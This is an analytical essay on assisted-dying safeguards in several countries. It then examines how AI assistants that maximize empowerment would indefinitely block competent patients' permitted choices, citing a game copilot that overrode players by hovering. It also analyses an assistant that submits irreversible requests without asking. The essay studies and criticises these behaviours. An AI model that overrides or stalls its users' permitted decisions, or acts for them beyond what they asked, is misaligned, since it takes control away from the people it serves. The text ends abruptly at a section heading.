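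### Cases that doctors do not report

Belgian doctors reported 4,486 cases in 2025 to the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia. The commission had recorded 33,647 cases by the end of 2023, according to *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*. Both figures include only the cases doctors reported, so researchers need other sources to study unreported ones.

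Tinne Smets and colleagues (2010) sent anonymous questionnaires to doctors who had certified a sample of deaths in 2007 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They asked what the doctors had done and worked out which answers described euthanasia. The doctors had reported only about 53% of these cases.

The doctors had also taken less care over the unreported cases, consulting another doctor in only 54.6% of them, compared with 97.5% of the reported cases. Overall, doctors skipped the consultation in nearly one case in four, but someone who saw only the commission's files would think it was one in 40.

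Few of the doctors seem to have been hiding anything. Those who considered what they had done to be euthanasia reported it 93% of the time. In about three-quarters of the unreported cases, the doctor had not considered it euthanasia. Patients may still be as badly protected as they would be if doctors were hiding cases, because a doctor who doesn't think the euthanasia law applies has no reason to follow its safeguards.

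A later Flemish survey of deaths in 2013 found that doctors had not reported about a third of cases. In the Netherlands, similar surveys put the reporting rate at 54% in 2001, about 80% in 2005 and 81% in 2015. Reporting has improved in both countries, but Dutch reviewers still did not see about one case in five more than a decade after the law took effect.

Colorado's health department can identify some of the gaps in its own records. Colleran and Doherty (2023) reported in *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* that 69 patients received prescriptions in 2017, the first year of the state's law. The department lacked the prescribing doctor's form for nine of them and the consulting doctor's form for 42. Both are Irish doctors who argue against legalization, but the latest official figures also show missing forms. The Colorado Department of Public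 Health and Environment's *Colorado End-of-Life Options Act, 2025* lists 580 patients with prescriptions, 489 prescribers' forms and 477 confirmations from a consulting doctor.

| Missing document | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber's form | 13% | 16% |
| Consulting doctor's confirmation | 61% | 18% |

Late filing may explain some of the missing 2025 forms but not all of them, because the department still had no consulting doctor's confirmation for 101 of the 516 patients from 2024, or for 88 of the 398 from 2023. A missing form doesn't prove that nobody gave a second opinion. Every prescriber who sent in a form signed a statement that the legal requirements had been met and that the paperwork was in the patient's records, but the department had no such statement for 91 patients in 2025.

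Colorado's law also gives the department no authority to ask doctors or families whether a patient used the prescription. The department knows that 512 of the 580 patients have died, but not how many of them died from taking the prescribed drugs.

### Mortier v. Belgium

Tom Mortier's mother had suffered from chronic depression for about 40 years when a Belgian doctor ended her life at her request in April 2012. Mortier learned of it the next day. He argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Belgium had failed to protect her right to life.

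In its 2022 judgment, the court examined the rules that apply before the death separately from the review after it. For a patient who is not expected to die soon, Belgian law requires opinions from two other doctors, one of them a psychiatrist or a specialist in the condition, and at least a month between the written request and the death. By five votes to two, the judges found that these rules were adequate and that the doctors' conduct had met the state's duty to protect the life of the patient in this case. They did not require Belgium to have an outside body approve the death beforehand.

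The court's judges unanimously found the later review inadequate. The doctor who performed the euthanasia was also co-chair of the federal commission that reviewed it. The commission normally works from an anonymised form, to protect patients and doctors, and opens the part with names only if it has doubts. A member who recognised their own case was expected to keep quiet, and nothing in the procedure stopped them from voting on it. The court also found that the prosecutors' first criminal investigation, which lasted about three years, had taken too long.

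The anonymity had a sensible purpose, but it prevented the other members from spotting a conflict of interest. A clerk who sees the names and removes any member connected to the case would solve most of the problem without identifying the patient to the rest.

The judgment also means that a state must properly review the death even if the procedure before it was careful. Mortier was entitled to have someone independent find out whether his mother's doctors had followed the law.

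### The proposed panel for England and Wales

The bill for England and Wales would have required an independent check before the death. In the version the House of Commons passed in June 2025, once two doctors were satisfied, a commissioner with experience as a senior judge would have referred the case to a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The panel would have had to hear from at least one of the doctors and, unless circumstances were exceptional, from the patient.

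At step 5, Jersey's co-ordinating doctor checks only that the earlier steps followed the law. The English panel would have had to be satisfied that the patient was terminally ill, had capacity and a settled wish to die, and was not being pressured by anyone. If so, it would have had to issue a certificate, even if its members regretted her decision. The panel therefore combined a procedural safeguard with a check of the eligibility criteria.

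If any member voted against the certificate or abstained, the panel had to refuse it. The error rates used earlier for doctors give a rough idea of this rule's likely effect.

| Decision rule | Impaired patients approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 14.3% |

A majority vote would produce fewer errors of both kinds than a single member would. A unanimity rule would prevent nearly all mistaken approvals but would refuse about 20 times as many sound requests as a majority vote. Real members would hear the same witnesses and discuss the case, so their errors would overlap and the differences between the rules would be smaller.

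A patient whom a panel had refused could ask the commissioner for a new panel only if the first had made a legal error, acted irrationally or treated her unfairly. An honest mistake about her state of mind would not have been enough. The clause covered only refusals, so a relative who believed the panel had missed signs of coercion could not have used it to challenge an approval.

The bill also had two waiting periods, which it called periods for reflection. Seven days had to pass between the first doctor's report and the second doctor's assessment. After the panel's approval, the patient had to wait another 14 days before making her final declaration, or 48 hours if her doctor expected her to die within a month. The seven-day period had no exception for patients close to death. A patient with ten days left at the time of the first report would have had about one day for both the second assessment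 and the panel hearing.

This version did not become law because it ran out of time in the House of Lords in the spring of 2026, according to ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026). Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, introduced a new bill in June. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill resources* calls it "essentially identical" to the earlier one. Humanists UK, which campaigned for the bill, counts three minor amendments in *Lauren Edwards MP’s Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026).

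MPs voted down the assisted dying bill by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). The vote was at second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principle, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the panel (Bone, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*, 2026). Opponents feared that relatives or others might coerce vulnerable people, and thought the bill did too little to protect disabled people. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, said that when he has to judge whether someone has six months to live, he is wrong as often as he is right. A panel could not have corrected such errors, because its members would have relied on the same kind of prediction.

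### Spain's check on paper

Spain's prior check, which Castillo's request went through, is quicker. Once the patient's doctors have approved a request, the president of the regional commission has two days to appoint a doctor and a lawyer, who then have seven days to examine it. They can interview the patient but do not have to. A patient whose own doctor refuses can complain to the commission, so mistaken refusals get some scrutiny there too.

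The commission that approved the request also reviews the case after the death, so it mainly checks how the doctors carried out the decision. An outside body would be more likely to notice that the approval was a mistake.

About a quarter of the people who applied in Spain in 2023 died before the process ended. The prior check probably explains only a small part of this, because patients must also make two requests at least 15 days apart and find doctors to assess them.

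### Do safeguards give an illusion of control?

José Pereira, a Canadian palliative care doctor, argued in "Legalizing euthanasia or assisted suicide: the illusion of safeguards and controls" (2011) that doctors regularly ignored the safeguards wherever assisted dying was legal, and that prosecutors did nothing about it. He cited Belgium, where doctors reported about half of euthanasia cases, and wrote that doctors ended the lives of about 900 people a year who had not explicitly asked to die.

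Jocelyn Downie, a Canadian law professor, and the Belgian researchers Kenneth Chambaere and Jan Bernheim replied in 2012. They accused Pereira of misreading some sources and relying on weak ones. They also argued that doctors ended lives without a request before legalization, and also do so in countries where assisted dying is illegal. In the Netherlands, such deaths fell from 0.8% of all deaths in 1990 to 0.4% in 2005. In Flanders, they fell from 3.2% in 1998, four years before the Belgian law, to 1.8% in 2007. Pereira answered that his main points still stood.

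The critics are right that these trends count against Pereira's suggestion that legalization makes doctors more careless. If legalization had led to many more deaths without a request, surveys in both countries should have shown a rise. The trends are not conclusive, though, because Dutch prosecutors already tolerated euthanasia in 1990 and doctors may have changed how they describe their decisions.

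Pereira has the stronger argument about reporting. Colleran and Doherty cite a Flemish study that identified 208 deaths in which doctors had used drugs to end life, 66 of them without an explicit request. Euthanasia under Belgian law requires a request, so doctors would not normally report those 66 deaths to the commission, and it would not review them. Researchers found both these deaths and the unreported euthanasia cases through anonymous surveys. A government that relied only on its review body's statistics would miss both. Repeating such surveys every few years, as the Dutch do, is therefore itself a safeguard, although the surveys cannot identify individual doctors.

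### When the safeguards keep eligible patients out

The assisted dying law in Victoria, Australia, in force since 2019, requires two medical assessments and then a government permit. Ben White, Lindy Willmott and colleagues interviewed 32 doctors who had taken part during its first year, and many described the approval process as slow and bureaucratic.

In a further study from 2023, White and colleagues interviewed 33 people, nearly all relatives who had supported someone through the process. The main obstacles were finding qualified and willing doctors, and the time the application took for someone already very ill. Some hospitals and care homes also refused to allow any part of the process on their premises. At the time, Victorian health professionals could not raise the subject unless the patient did first. Legislators meant this rule to prevent pressure, but it also kept the option from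 patients who had never heard of it.

The permit was probably a minor cause of delay, since the department had only three working days to decide. A patient in a remote town might spend weeks finding two doctors, and they could not assess her by video without legal risk. A federal law bans using phones or the internet to counsel or incite suicide, and in 2023 the Federal Court ruled that it covers assisted dying. The ban is meant to protect people in a suicidal crisis, but it also lengthens the process for patients whom state law treats differently.

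These interviews can't show how many eligible patients failed to get through the process. People who gave up early, or died before they found a doctor, are hard for researchers to find, and relatives who agree to an interview may have had unusually bad or good experiences. The relatives praised Victoria's care navigators, health workers whose job is to explain the process and find willing doctors. Navigators can reduce delays for patients without relaxing any test of capacity or voluntariness.

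## Why an assistant that maximizes empowerment would block the choice

Assisted-dying laws unintentionally prevent some eligible patients from getting help to die, because a doctor is hard to find or a form takes too long. Because of how researchers define empowerment, an assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment would stop nearly all eligible patients, even if its designers had never thought about assisted dying.

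### What empowerment measures

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a single measure of an agent's prospects that applies to any creature. Sugar is good for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and the paper argues that all three give their owner more options. Counting the available actions does not measure those options, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times. The paper therefore uses information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from a signal, and treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through what it later perceives.

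Let *X* be the actions a person takes over some period and *Y* the state of the world at the end of it. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*) log₂ [*P*(*y*|*x*) / *P*(*y*)],

added up over every action *x* and state *y*. Here *P*(*x*) is how often the person takes action *x*, *P*(*y*|*x*) is the chance that state *y* follows it, and *P*(*y*) is the overall chance of *y*. If the person's actions make no difference to what happens, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal, the logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

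Mutual information depends on habits. Someone who takes the same action every day shows no influence by this formula, though they may have plenty. Empowerment is therefore the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

*E* = max *I*(*X*; *Y*), taken over all possible *P*(*x*).

Empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. In the 2005 version, *Y* was the agent's later sensor readings. Later researchers often use states of the world instead, as in the examples below.

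If a patient can answer yes or no, and the two answers reliably lead to different results, she has one bit of empowerment. If her speech device swaps one answer in ten, she has about 0.53 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) began *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They equated zero empowerment with the agent's death, and wrote that maximizing empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. That drive is useful for an animal or a robot that has to look after itself.

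*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed also using the measure to protect people. A robot that acted to preserve a person's empowerment would have a reason to keep them safe without needing a definition of "harm". Salge and Polani treated this as secondary to the robot's main task and did not present it as a complete ethics for robots. But if a designer makes preserving the person's empowerment the robot's whole objective, the robot has an incentive to prevent the person's death whether or not the person wants to live.

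### A patient with eight futures

Suppose the Jersey patient with motor neurone disease can reliably bring about any of eight distinct futures, such as staying at home, moving to a hospice or trying a new drug. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If an assisted death becomes available, she has nine possible futures, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Once she has died, her actions can no longer change anything.

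| Situation | Futures she can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted death unavailable | 8 | 3 bits |
| Assisted death available but unused | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| After an assisted death | None | 0 bits |

The measure therefore rewards having the option and penalizes using it. An assistant cannot collect the reward and also avoid the penalty, because an option counts only if her action would really bring it about. If the assistant would always step in, she has eight futures, not nine. (A badly designed assistant might leave its own interventions out of the calculation. It would then score her as having nine futures while stopping her every time she chose the ninth.)

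The reward is also too small to matter for anyone who might use the option. Suppose the patient's illness gives her a one-in-30 chance of dying each day, so that she can expect about 30 more days, and the assistant adds up her empowerment over those days. Blocking the option gives a total of 3 × 30 = 90 bits. Leaving it open gives about 95 bits if she never uses it, but only 3.17 if she uses it today. If she has a chance *u* of using it on any given day, the expected total is

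3.17 / [1 − (29/30)(1 − *u*)].

This falls below 90 once *u* exceeds about one in 500, which corresponds to a 5.5% chance that she will ever use the option. The assistant would therefore leave the option open only for people who almost certainly don't want it.

### Why the postponement never ends

If the assistant blocks the patient's request today, it faces the same comparison tomorrow. Letting her go ahead would still leave her with zero bits of empowerment from then on, and stopping her would still leave her with more. The formula does not include the number of requests, so asking every day for six months has the same effect as asking once. The assistant would therefore keep blocking her, whereas Austria's 12-week waiting period ends automatically.

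The formula also leaves out her reasons, and it counts her suffering only where it limits what she can do. Eight futures that she finds unbearable are worth the same 3 bits as eight that she would enjoy. As her illness progresses, the eight futures may shrink to four (2 bits) and then to two (1 bit), but blocking still scores higher than allowing the choice. The scores become equal only when her actions no longer affect what happens, and by then she cannot effectively ask for anything.

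Even if two doctors found her capable, informed and free from pressure, the calculation would not change. The objective therefore works like the capacity test that nobody can pass. It would also stop someone in a suicidal crisis, who does need to be kept safe and put in touch with other people immediately. The assistant would be right to stop that person, but its reason would apply equally to everyone else, and it would keep blocking them for years after the crisis had passed.

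How early the assistant intervenes depends on how far ahead it looks. In Jersey, the death normally cannot take place until the 14th day after the first request. An assistant that looked three weeks ahead would already have a reason not to send the first message, while one that looked only one day ahead would send it without objection and intervene just before the death.

A designer might try to remove the penalty by averaging the patient's empowerment over the days she is alive instead of adding it up. Death would then carry no penalty, but an early death could raise the score, which is a far worse problem than the original one. A patient who has ten days at 3 bits followed by ten days at 1 bit averages 2 bits if she lives through all of them and 3 bits if she dies after the tenth. The assistant would score higher if anyone whose empowerment was declining died early, including people who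 had never asked to die.

### The copilot that kept hovering

A similar conflict has appeared in working software, though only in a video game. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), trained a copilot to help people play Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags, which most people find very difficult. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It learned from a reward of the form

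*reward* = *reward for the task* + *c* × *player's empowerment*,

where *c* sets how much empowerment counts. Calculating channel capacity would have been too slow for a live game, so the researchers used a rough substitute. From each state they simulated ten random sequences of moves and measured how widely the final positions varied.

The researchers first tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 30.7% of games with this copilot, compared with 8.5% with a copilot trained without the empowerment term. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action did about equally well with either copilot.

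Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier. They rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

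When *c* was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and concentrate on hovering. Du and colleagues attributed this to too much emphasis on stability. Although the player's goal is to land, landing lowers empowerment as they estimated it, because a craft in the air can still end up in many places, whereas a craft on the ground mostly stays where it is.

The paper does not report how high *c* had to be or how often the copilot hovered, so this is an observation made while tuning the system, not a measured result. The copilot also used a proxy for empowerment, and only a game was at stake. Still, it shows an assistant overriding the people it was meant to empower because completing their task would have lowered its estimate of their power. With a small weight, the same term nearly doubled the players' success rate.

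Keeping the weight on empowerment small would not turn an override into a procedural safeguard, though it works when a designer can play thousands of games and pick the best value. Suppose an assistant gets one point for carrying out the dying patient's request and 0.005 points for each bit of empowerment in each day of her life. It would help her if she could expect to live less than about 68 days and stop her if she could expect to live longer. With 30 days left, blocking her preserves about 87 bits, worth 0.43 points, which is less than the point for helping. With 1,000 days left, blocking her preserves nearly 3,000 bits, worth about 15 points.

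In effect, the weight creates an eligibility criterion based on prognosis, like Jersey's limits of six and 12 months. But a developer would have set it while adjusting software, and the patient could not read it or campaign to change it. The assistant would also treat people with the same prognosis differently. If the patient could reach only two futures besides death, she would have 1 bit a day to lose instead of 3, and the switch would come at about 200 days. The assistant would be readier to help severely disabled people die than others with the same reasons, just because they could do less. That would justify the fears for disabled people that opponents of the bill for England and Wales raised.

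### What later methods do differently

Du and colleagues turned to empowerment because the main alternative, inferring what the person wants, can fail badly. In a simple grid world, they trapped a simulated person among blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates succeeded every time when one of them was correct. When neither was correct, it succeeded in only 55% of trials, and it sometimes failed because it had put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, although the person took more steps to reach the goal. Later researchers have kept this advantage while changing what they measure.

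Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when the person behaves as they really do, rather than the maximum over all the ways they could behave. It is easier to estimate from observed behaviour, so the method can handle more complicated settings. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their assistant helped a simulated cook score 91 points, compared with 5 for Du's method and 69 for an assistant that acted at random. They did not test it with real people.

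They also proved that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough period,

√*E* ≤ (*β* / *e*) *J*.

Here *E* is effective empowerment, *J* is people's average success at getting what they want, *β* is how consistently they choose what serves their goals, and *e* is about 2.718. Raising empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for *J*. This assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world and that every state can be reached.

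The result is encouraging for an assistant that knows nothing about its user. But *J* is an average over every possible goal, so it can be high while people with particular goals do badly. A patient who has settled on an assisted death has one of those goals, and the theorem does not protect her. The paper warns that maximizing empowerment may conflict with what a person wants. In its example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one.

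Another problem with effective empowerment is that it falls when a person's behaviour becomes predictable. If the patient were equally likely to choose any of her nine futures, she would have 3.17 bits. If she is 90% likely to choose an assisted death and the other 10% is split evenly among the rest, she has about 0.77 bits, even before she acts. She therefore scores lower once she has made up her mind than while she is undecided, although laws like Jersey's require a settled decision.

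*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a more practical method to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. The method finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability as a whole (above one in 16 in the user study), and trains the assistant to suggest that much and then stop. The assistant therefore fills in the routine parts and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

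Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and the programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

This assistant would have no reason to block anything, because it has learned only to complete predictable text and then stop, and its training doesn't penalize a later loss of options. If it were helping the Jersey patient write to the Assisted Dying Service, it might fill in her address and the date and let her write the request herself. That is much closer to respecting her choice than anything a copilot with a high *c* would do.

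The risk is that the assistant would act for the patient, not that it would block her. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could recognize when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. After months of consistent statements, the patient's next request for an assisted death would be highly predictable. If the assistant submitted it without asking, it would undo the rule that she must request each step herself, and she could no longer stop the process by doing nothing. Being able to predict what someone will do is a good reason to finish a line of code for them, but not to make an irreversible choice for them.

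In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace channel capacity with a metric of human power based on the goals a person can attain. They say channel capacity has no clear link to achieving goals.

### The debate over Cannell's proposal

The sharpest argument about empowerment and the wish to die took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." He reasoned that people's values may change unpredictably and that a mistaken description of them could be disastrous, but that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence will usually help people whatever they want in the long run. He recognized that, on this view, an agent about to die has almost no empowerment.

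A commenter called JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she decided that she did not consent to go on living and wanted to die, with a ceremony and some art. Cannell answered that an AI concerned only with her empowerment would never want her to give up. He added that by then it might have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered, and that an AI empowering humanity as a whole might tolerate some suicides. She replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the design had failed.

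Her scenario is fanciful, but it removes the usual reasons for doubting such a choice. She is not ill, rushed or short of information, and she has already tried the alternatives. If an AI would still stop her, it must have a reason other than the possibility that the choice might be mistaken.

Stephen Zhao, who had considered doing research on human empowerment, argued that the problem extends well beyond death. People have fewer options while they are on a submarine trip or tied to a tree in protest, but they want to be able to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. He cited the hovering copilot as evidence that too much emphasis on empowerment can prevent this. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, similarly objected that such an AI would want people to gain power and never spend it.

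Cannell thought the lunar lander proved little because the game was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live on the surface for years, an assistant that planned far enough ahead would calculate that landing preserved more options than hovering. His post described a grid-world experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues that supports this. An assistant with a short planning horizon stopped its companion from entering a tunnel, where few moves were possible. With a longer horizon, it no longer blocked the tunnel, and the companion could reach a reward at the far end.

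This works well for landings, tunnels and many submarine trips, because new options appear afterwards. It makes matters worse for an assisted death, because none appear and a longer horizon only adds more lost days. Zhao also pointed out that somebody has to choose the horizon. If it is too short, the AI objects to every commitment, and if it is too long, the AI never lets people spend their savings.

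Cannell partly accepted this. He agreed that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and suggested combining it with learned human values for the short term. A patient with three weeks to live has little long term left, at least without the technology that Cannell hopes will let people outlive their bodies. So by his account, her values should count for much more than her empowerment.

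### Does Cannell's tumour example reach a settled request?

However, Cannell did not concede on suicide. He argued that any fully successful alignment method would prevent it, so he counted it as a success that empowerment does too. He had in mind an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Cannell's main example is Bob, a happy man until a cosmic ray strikes his brain and causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and Cannell held that the earlier Bob's wish to live outweighs the later Bob's wish to die. The later Bob would probably accept a treatment that removed the effects of the tumour. Cannell wrote more generally that suffering causes suicidal thinking, and that nearly everyone would end the suffering without dying if they could.

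Stopping Bob is clearly right. He needs company and urgent medical care, and he may well be grateful for both. But soft paternalism already justifies intervening, because a tumour is distorting his judgment, and the four tests of a genuine procedure justify it too. A doctor can detect the tumour without treating Bob's wish as proof of it, and treatment may remove the cause of the wish. An assisted-dying law would also stop him, since he has no terminal illness and a competent assessor should find that his decision is not his own. The example supports examining a choice, but it does not show that anyone should override one that has passed the examination.

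The Jersey patient's case differs in three important ways. Her disease has damaged her muscles but left her judgment intact. Her earlier self need not disagree with her, because she may have said long before she fell ill that she would want this. And no treatment that she could bear would end her suffering while she lives. Cannell's general argument depends on such a treatment existing, so it leaves open what should happen when there isn't one. If a very capable AI found a cure, it could offer it to her, and she would probably accept without anyone needing to override her.

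Giving priority to the earlier self also has consequences Cannell would probably not want. Suppose a patient has asked for an assisted death for two years, and then a small stroke lifts her mood and she withdraws the request. If earlier wishes always outweigh later ones that a brain injury produced, someone should hold her to the request. Jersey's law, by contrast, lets her withdraw at any time before the final act. Giving this priority only to the wish to live would assume the conclusion the example was supposed to establish.

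Cannell also argued that an AI could satisfy both the happy and the suicidal versions of Bob by bringing about more worlds with happy Bobs and fewer with suicidal ones. That is a reason to prevent tumours and depression, which nobody disputes, but the patient is already ill and cannot exchange her life for another version of it. He also expected more intelligent agents to give more weight to the distant future, but the patient has no distant future.

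His last argument was that most people are not suicidal and would prefer others not to die by suicide, and that this shared preference would eventually prevail. This may be an accurate prediction of what an AI would do if it combined everyone's wishes. But as a justification for stopping a particular person, it relies on the majority's disapproval, which the German constitutional court rejected as a ground for banning assistance with suicide.

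The strongest point in Cannell's favour is that an AI will often be unable to tell whether someone who says they want to die is like Bob or like the Jersey patient. Most are much more like Bob, and a mistake is irreversible. An assistant with only a few alarming messages to go on should therefore try to keep the person safe and bring in other people. But this argument depends on *p*, the probability that the choice is mistaken, which should fall as doctors examine the patient and she repeats her request.

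An assistant that maximizes empowerment never uses *p*. It would stop Bob even if it didn't know about the tumour. It would also stop him if surgeons removed the tumour and he still wanted to die ten years later, after every assessment a law could require.

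## When a measure of human power makes an assistant ask for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham designed their human-power metric partly to account for people's mistakes, which empowerment does not do. They show that an assistant using the metric will sometimes ask a person to confirm an instruction before carrying it out, so an objective based on power can produce something like a procedural safeguard. But they prove this only for an assistant that ignores the future. An assistant that values people's later power behaves much more like an empowerment maximizer.

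### From single goals to long-term power

The metric starts from goals, where a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want, such as all those in which she lives at home. The assistant considers every possible goal, without trying to work out which one she has. For each, it predicts how she would act if she had that goal, including her likely mistakes, and estimates how well she would do.

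The result for each goal is her goal-attainment capability, *C*. This is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she never can. Otherwise,

*C* now = *γ* × expected *C* at the next step,

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes delay costly. *C* is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for the time it takes. If *γ* is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in five steps has a capability of 0.951.

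Her individual power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

added up over all possible goals. The exponent could be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The Jersey patient's eight futures are still worth 3 bits if she can count on reaching whichever one she picks, but only 2.7 bits if she fails one time in ten.

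An assistant's actions usually affect other people too. As Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, pointed out, earlier work on empowerment assumed a single user in isolation, although homes and hospitals contain many people, and helping one can weaken another. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at a given moment into

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

added up over people. The number *ξ* sets how much inequality matters. Each term in the sum is in effect a score for powerlessness. With *ξ* at 1, the score is 1 for a person with 0 bits, ½ for a person with 1 bit and ⅛ for a person with 3 bits. Taking away someone's last bit adds ½ to the total, and no gain to another person who already has a bit can make up for that.

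Long-term power is

*L* = −log₂ (expected value of Σ *δ*^*t* 2^(−*ηP*)),

added up over all future steps *t*. Here *δ* sets how much later power counts, and *η* discourages trading a good period for a bad one. (The full formula has another exponent for uncertainty, which is 1 here.)

The assistant then favors actions that lead to a higher *L*, but does not always choose the best one. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the assistant is 2^*β* times as likely to take it, where *β* is the strength of maximization. Heitzig and Potham keep *β* finite because the metric probably misses some aspects of power, and an assistant that fully maximized the metric could badly damage those aspects.

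An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), tested a similar metric in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The experiment did not involve irreversible instructions, so the evidence on those is purely mathematical.

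### One confirmation, then obedience

In Proposition 8 of the newer paper, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B. Before she says which, the assistant chooses a number *k* and binds itself to act once she has given the same answer *k* times in a row. She makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each answer. If her answers conflict, they start again. Her capability for either goal is then

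*C* = *γ*^*k* (1 − *ε*)^*k* / (1 − *γ*^*k* [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k* − *ε*^*k*]).

The top line is the chance that she gets every answer in a round right, discounted for the *k* steps it takes. The square bracket is the chance that her answers conflict and she needs another round. With *ε* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, the results are:

| Answers required | Capability | Chance that the assistant ends up doing the wrong thing | Average number of steps |
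|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 |

A second answer prevents most of the mistakes and adds a delay of about a step and a half. A third would prevent most of the rest, but so few remain that the extra delay outweighs the benefit. The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

How often the assistant asks for confirmation depends on the person's error rate and patience. If 1% of her answers are wrong, it obeys immediately. At 30% it asks twice. At 48% it asks only once, because someone who answers almost at random will often fail to confirm a correct instruction. If she errs 10% of the time but is less patient, with a *γ* of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the assistant doesn't ask because she would lose too much by waiting. Oregon's exemption for patients close to death follows similar reasoning.

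The exact number of confirmations is less reliable than the general pattern. The earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham used the same error rate and patience but had the assistant ask for confirmation twice, only because it did not discount the first round of answers.

An assistant that maximizes channel capacity, the older measure of empowerment, would have no reason to ask for confirmation. Channel capacity assumes that people use their actions as well as possible, so a choice between A and B counts as 1 bit no matter how often the person misspeaks. Heitzig and Potham add that such an assistant would obey at once if it discounted delayed effects, as the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does.

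This contrast depends on where the mistake happens. If the patient's speech device swaps one answer in ten, the error occurs in the channel and lowers its capacity. Requiring two matching answers would raise her empowerment from 0.53 bits to about 0.9. An empowerment maximizer therefore has a reason to guard against a faulty device but not against a confused user.

The proposition assumes that the assistant promises to act after *k* matching answers, but Heitzig and Potham argue separately that it would have a reason to make such promises. People can plan better when they know how the assistant will react, and this increases their capability. The promise also matters to whether the confirmation step is a genuine procedure, because the assistant fixes the number of questions in advance and the person can get what she asked for by answering consistently.

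### Mistakes that people repeat

Proposition 8 also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. This is reasonable for slips of the tongue, but wrong for a patient who will probably give the same answer again because her depression makes her certain that no treatment will help, or because her son is standing beside her.

If a person who is mistaken always repeats the mistake, asking twice only wastes time. At a 10% error rate, her capability falls from 0.891 with one answer to 0.882 with two, so an assistant that modelled her correctly would not ask for confirmation. An assistant that wrongly assumed her errors were independent would ask, get the same answer and put the risk of a mistake at 1.2% when it was still 10%. A second medical opinion can give a patient false reassurance in the same way if both doctors tend to make the same mistake.

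A confirmation step is therefore more like the second request in Jersey's law than the capacity assessment. In a suicidal crisis, a second yes a minute after the first is almost no evidence that the decision is settled.

### When later power counts

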